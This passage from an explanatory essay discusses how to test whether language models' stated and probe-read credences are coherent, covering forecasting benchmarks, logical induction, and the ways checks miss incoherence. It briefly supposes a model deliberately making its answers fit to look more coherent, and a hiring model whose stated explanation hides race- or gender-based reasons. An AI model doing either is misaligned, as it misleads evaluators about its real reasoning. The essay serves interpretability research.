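A large gap also doesn't show which answer to change. When the gap exceeded 0.5, the implied answer was closer to the truth in 64 per cent of cases for Gemini but only 28 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5. Across all items, no model's implied answers were closer to the truth more than half the time.

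Sometimes, though, the check finds a clear mistake. One item described 300 batteries from two production lines and asked how likely a battery was to keep most of its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever line it came from. DeepSeek answered 0.67, the success rate among the batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly. Most of those came from the older line, whose batteries lasted longer when charged slowly. DeepSeek's answers about each line implied the correct figure, 0.605. The conflict showed that its direct answer did not account for the difference between the lines.

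### Comparing forecasters, finding errors and trusting one answer

Average coherence can help compare forecasters who differ widely in ability. Ranking Potash's seven models by average gap gives nearly the same order as ranking them by average error (rank correlation about 0.85). But the ranking is unreliable for two similar models. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, yet Gemini's average error was 0.73 and GLM's was 0.41.

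Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 sets of related questions about events up to 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. GPT-4o, reasoning before each answer, failed 49 per cent of the negation checks, 66 per cent of the product-rule checks and 7 per cent of the implication checks. Once the answers are known, researchers can test whether the coherence of forecasts predicted their accuracy over several years rather than a few months.

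How well a coherence check finds suspect answers depends on the model. The share of a model's total error that comes from answers with a gap above 0.5 is the number of those answers times their average error, divided by the total error. For Gemini, they make up 19 per cent of the answers and 44 per cent of the total error, so a person with limited time would do well to check them first. For GPT-6.1 Sol, only two of 130 answers have a gap that large, and they contain about 3 per cent of the total error. A coherence check can find fewer of a model's errors as the model becomes more coherent.

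Certifying a single answer is even harder, because a small gap doesn't guarantee a small error. GPT-6.1 Sol's gap was at most 0.1 in 94 of the 130 cases. Its average error in those cases was 0.25, or about six percentage points near 50 per cent, and they accounted for more than half of its total error. Gemini's average error when its gap was that small was 0.41, or about ten points. So even if the correlations carry over to probes, passing the check would make a large error in a probe's credence in one open claim less likely, but wouldn't rule it out.

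## How can a competent model be incoherent and still pass?

A system can be very good at a task while its credences conflict, as the chess program's contradictory ratings show. One reason is that no reasoner with limited time can be fully coherent. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Nobody had proved or refuted the conjecture when the paper came out. A mathematician who knows how many cases people have checked might give it a credence of 0.98 and its negation 0.02.

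These credences obey the negation rule and seem sensible. But full coherence also requires a credence of 1 in every claim that the axioms of arithmetic imply, and 0 in every claim that they rule out. If the axioms imply the conjecture or rule it out, her 0.98 is incoherent, and she can't correct it without settling the conjecture.

### Logical omniscience

Garrabrant and colleagues show how the implication rule leads to this demand. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. The implication rule then requires at least as much credence in the claim about the digit as in 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit and gives each of the ten possibilities a credence of 0.1 breaks the rule, although nobody could do better without a calculation. Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for the ability to recognise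 every logical consequence.

In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker requirement, that credences only have to respect the implications a person knows. This fits the betting argument for coherence, because a bettor can be sure of profiting from someone's credence of 0.1 in the right digit only if he has worked out the digit himself.

Most coherence checks already follow something like Hacking's proposal. They use only relations the researcher knows. In the valuations they rely on, "and", "or" and "not" have their usual logical meanings, but Goldbach's conjecture is a simple claim that could be true or false. The mathematician's credence of 0.98 passes these checks, as it should.

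Hacking's proposal leaves open what credence to give a claim before anyone has proved or refuted it. Garrabrant and colleagues offer a partial answer called logical induction, which treats credences as prices in a market that opens every day. A slow process adds newly proved theorems to a list, and traders buy and sell bets on statements. One trader might compare the price of a statement with that of its double negation, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. The only requirement on the prices is that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum.

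This condition is weaker than the ban on Dutch books, which rules out even one guaranteed profit. A logical inductor, meaning any system that meets the condition, can lose a little to a trader many times, as long as its total losses stay bounded. Its prices converge to a coherent set. It can also recognise patterns before it has proofs. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. For large enough n, the inductor will, by day n, give a credence near 1 to the claim that the nth output is 0, 1 or 2, even if running the program would take far longer.

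The algorithm is guaranteed to be fully coherent only in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues give no useful bound on how long convergence takes. They call it "ultimately impractical". On any particular day, its credences in some related claims may conflict badly. So even a reasoner designed to handle logical uncertainty well can be incoherent whenever someone might test it.

### Should a language model be coherent at all?

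Hofweber and colleagues ask whether incoherence is a fault in a language model at all. A toaster is neither rational nor irrational, because the norms of rationality don't apply to it. On one argument, the same is true of language models. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, but a model's training text contradicts itself. A model that has learned this text faithfully may therefore give both a claim and its negation a probability above 0.5, and it would be doing what its training rewarded.

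Hofweber and colleagues accept this argument for models that have only learned to predict text. They reject it for models with further training in truthfulness, because such models aim at accurate credences, and for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are more accurate. They concede that human raters reward what the raters believe to be true, and that these beliefs may not be close enough to the truth.

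Even for a truthful model, a violation is hard to interpret, because the model may have either failed to be coherent or correctly learned contradictory text. Researchers need to control the training data to separate these explanations. Hofweber and colleagues report that Hase and colleagues (2024) did this by training a new model on partly artificial text whose incoherence they could measure. The model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was.

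A researcher who uses a probe to estimate what is true has reason to want coherent credences, whichever norms apply to the model. She also needs to know how her check could miss incoherence. The table lists five ways this can happen and a remedy for each. Researchers have tried most of the remedies on models' outputs, but hardly any on probes.

| How incoherence escapes | Remedy | Tried on outputs? | Tried on probes? |
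|---|---|---|---|
| Violations are rare or involve untested claims | A deliberate search for violations | Yes, on chess ratings and legal predictions | Apparently not |
| The model recognises an obvious pair and makes the answers fit | Indirect relations between claims | In part, with rules linking several claims | Apparently not |
| Training on the checks improves only the checks | Held-out rules | Yes, on forecasts | In part, on pairs of opposed statements |
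| The probe averages conflicting heuristics | Several layers and probes | Not applicable | In part, mostly to compare how well the probes do |
| The model's decisions don't use what the probe reads | Comparison with the model's choices | Yes, in 2026 | Only a related test that changed activations |

### Rare violations

Suppose that 1 per cent of all claim sets violate a rule and a researcher tests 200 at random. Each set passes with probability 0.99, so the probability that all 200 pass is

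0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

About one time in seven, she would find no violations at all. To learn what a clean result does establish, we can look for the violation rate r at which n clean checks would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − r) ≈ −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) ≈ −r, so r ≈ 3/n. After 200 clean checks, she can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1.5 per cent.

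| True violation rate | Probability that 200 checks find nothing | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.00004 | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 0.13 | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.82 | 2,995 |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.98 | 29,956 |

The calculation assumes that the checks are independent. If the researcher derives ten claim sets from each of 20 base claims, and the sets from one base claim tend to pass or fail together, her 200 checks may provide little more evidence than 20 independent ones. At a violation rate of 1 per cent, 20 independent checks would find nothing 82 per cent of the time. The bound also applies only to the kind of claim she sampled, so clean results on football don't establish coherence on economics. Nor do clean results on pairs of claims rule out a conflict among three, like the one in the doctor's beliefs about genes.

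A deliberate search can find violations faster than random sampling, and in chess it found up to nine times as many. For a probe, the researcher could start with some claim sets, vary their wording and subjects, keep those with the largest violations and repeat. She would have to verify the logical relations again after every change, because a small edit can mean that one claim is no longer the negation of another. The search may also end up producing strange sentences that nobody would ask about.

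A search doesn't sample at random, so the violations it finds can't be used to estimate how common violations are. If it finds none, the probe may still be incoherent. Fluri and colleagues point out that one counterexample is enough to prove inconsistency, but proving consistency is computationally hard for most properties. The researcher therefore needs a random sample to estimate the rate of violations and a search to find out how bad they can be.

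### Obvious pairs

A model can recognise a negation by its form, even when it reads the claim and its negation in separate prompts. When it reads "A European team will not win the World Cup", it might evaluate the claim that a European team will win and reverse the result.

This is a reasonable way to handle negation. But both credences then come from a single estimate, so their agreement is no evidence that the estimate fits the model's other credences. For example, the model might give a European win 0.6 and its negation 0.4, yet give a South American win 0.7. A model might also deliberately make its answers fit to appear more coherent than it is, which would make a clean result even weaker evidence.

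A model can become more consistent in one way while becoming less consistent in another. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's beliefs stay the same as a text grows longer. They used multiple-choice questions on which every option was correct, so that a model's skill at the task couldn't distort the result. Further training on code and mathematics made beliefs more consistent in this sense, but it also increased logical failures. Larger size alone did not make models more consistent. The study used outputs, so it doesn't show whether probes' credences follow the same pattern of greater stability and more logical failures.

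A researcher can make the relation harder to recognise by using equivalent claims that look different. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is equivalent to the claim that every whole number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. If the conjecture is true, we can take any whole number greater than 5 and subtract 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd. The result is an even number of at least 4, so it is the sum of two primes, and the number we subtracted is the third. Conversely, if the three-prime claim is true, adding 2 to any even number greater than 2 gives a sum of three primes. Because this sum is even, one of the primes must be 2, and the other two add up to the original number.

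Coherent credences in the two claims must be equal. A probe that gives 0.98 to the first and 0.80 to the second fails this test, and simply reversing its credence when a claim contains "not" would not help it pass.

Chains can also expose small errors that add up. Suppose a researcher writes eleven equivalent claims, each an obvious rewording of the one before, and the probe's credences rise in steps of 0.02 from 0.40 to 0.60. Each neighbouring pair has an arbitrage metric of about 0.0004, far below the usual threshold of 0.01, but the first and last claims have a metric of 0.041 and fail.

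Chains of one-way implications are less useful. If A implies B and B implies C, credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 are coherent. The credence in C could fall by 0.7 without violating the implication from A to C.

The problem that Hacking addressed limits the remedy. The more steps a relation takes to prove, the less we learn from a violation, because a competent reasoner may not have found the proof. If proving two claims equivalent takes a hundred pages, a probe that gives them different credences is incoherent in the full sense, but this is hardly a fault. The best relations are too indirect for a model to handle by a trick with wording, but their proofs are short enough that we could expect the model to respect them.

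### Training on the checks

A model or probe penalised in training for violating a rule can learn to satisfy that rule without becoming more coherent in general. When ArbitrageForecaster corrected forecasts for negation, it doubled the violations of the product rule. Tests on held-out rules are meant to detect this, but some of those rules provide less independent evidence than they seem to.

Suppose training has taught a probe to obey the negation, paraphrase and conjunction rules, and the researcher holds out disjunction. "A or B" means the same as the negation of "not A and not B". The conjunction rule limits the credence in "not A and not B" to the smaller of 1 − p(A) and 1 − p(B), and the negation rule then gives

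p(A or B) ≥ 1 − min(1 − p(A), 1 − p(B)) = max(p(A), p(B))

This is the lower limit in the disjunction rule, and the upper limit follows in the same way. A probe that has learned the three rules for all the claims involved must also pass the held-out check.

A three-way partition is a better held-out rule. It doesn't follow from the three trained rules, because a constant output of 0.5 satisfies all of them but violates the partition rule. In general, a held-out rule tests something new if some set of credences violates it while obeying every trained rule.

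Held-out rules also become less useful once the checks are public, because later models may learn from text that contains them. A researcher can write new claims about new subjects, but she can't keep inventing new rules because there are only a few basic ones.

### Conflicting heuristics

Hess and Levine suggest that a model's beliefs may come from many internal heuristics. A linear probe adds their contributions, and the total can be coherent even if the contributions aren't. In the table, two heuristics contribute to the probe's score for a claim and for its negation. The brackets show the credence each score would give alone.

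| Case | Source | Score for A | Score for "not A" | Sum of credences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cancel | First heuristic | 3 (0.95) | 1 (0.73) | 1.68 |
| | Second heuristic | −1 (0.27) | −3 (0.05) | 0.32 |
| | Probe | 2 (0.88) | −2 (0.12) | 1.00 |
| Heuristics disagree | First heuristic | 3 (0.95) | −3 (0.05) | 1.00 |
| | Second heuristic | −3 (0.05) | 3 (0.95) | 1.00 |
| | Probe | 0 (0.50) | 0 (0.50) | 1.00 |

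In the first case, both heuristics violate the negation rule badly, and the probe passes only because their errors are in opposite directions and cancel. The violation will reappear on any subject to which the second heuristic doesn't respond. In the second case, each heuristic is coherent, but one gives a credence near 1 and the other a credence near 0. The probe's 0.5 looks like genuine uncertainty, although the model might confidently give opposite answers to prompts that activate different heuristics.

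A researcher can look for such conflicts by training probes at several layers and on several kinds of statement, then treating two probes' credences in the same claim as credences in two paraphrases of it. In the second case, if one probe picked up only the first heuristic and another picked up only the second heuristic, their credences would be 0.95 and 0.05, and the arbitrage metric would be about 1.7.

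Studies have compared the accuracy or coherence of probes and layers, but mostly tested each one separately. In a joint check, probes at an early and a late layer may disagree only because the network is still calculating at the early one. Probes trained on the same statements may also all miss the same conflict. The conflict may not matter if the network always adds the contributions together before using them, because the total then predicts its behavior better than either part does.

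### Credences that the model doesn't act on

A probe might read a coherent representation that plays no part in the model's decisions. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that interviews job candidates, recommends whom to hire and explains why. The recommendation might depend on a candidate's race or gender while the explanation gives other reasons. Similarly, a probe could find coherent credences about who is best qualified even if the recommendation didn't depend on them.

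A researcher can detect this by comparing credences with choices. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did so for the outputs of nine models. They used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result.

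For each case, the researchers asked for 16 outputs. Three expressed a probability, one as a number, one as a choice between five ranges and one as a choice between phrases such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Some prompts gave a probability above which the model should act, some gave the relative severity of the two possible mistakes, and some offered a bet. For example, a bet might gain 4 points if the patient has the disease and lose 1 point otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, the expected gain is 4p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.2. A model that puts the probability at 0.3 should therefore accept if its goal is to maximise expected points.

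Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, could account for all 16 outputs. They assumed that the probability of choosing an action such as screening rises with z:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β ln(z / (1 − z)), with β > 0

Here P is the probability that the model chooses the action, and α and β are constants fitted for each kind of decision. They estimated z from the three probability judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions. Then they estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgments.

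For the most capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve them. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other outputs combined. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their decisions depended more on the wording. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take an equivalent action described differently.

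These results suggest that capable models act on something like a degree of belief, at least in decisions of this kind. But they don't show that those degrees of belief are coherent, because all 16 prompts in a case concern the same event. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, and acts on each. Its decisions about rain would fit z = 0.8, and its decisions about no rain would fit z = 0.6. It would do well on Smolin and Wilder's test, yet someone could sell it a bet that pays 1 if it rains and another that pays 1 if it doesn't, collect 1.4 in total, and pay out only 1.

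Smolin and Wilder see their method as a counterpart to research on activations, but they didn't use probes. A researcher could add a probe and test whether its credences predict the 13 decisions as well as z does. If z predicts them well and the probe doesn't, the probe is probably measuring something that the model doesn't act on.

Good predictions wouldn't prove that the model uses the representation, because a probe that read a human judge's opinions might predict the decisions too. To test whether the model uses it, the researcher would have to change the representation and see whether the decisions change, as in the example of the umbrella and the newspaper. When Schouten and colleagues altered activations, they measured the effect on a probe's credences, not on the model's choices.

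It also matters when the probe reads the activations. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases in every area, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. Typically, about half of the variation in a case's answers depended on which passage the model had written. A probe applied to the claim before the model starts to reason may therefore measure a different credence from the one behind the decision. Reading the activations after the reasoning avoids this problem, but by then the text may contain much of the conclusion, and the probe could be detecting it from the words.
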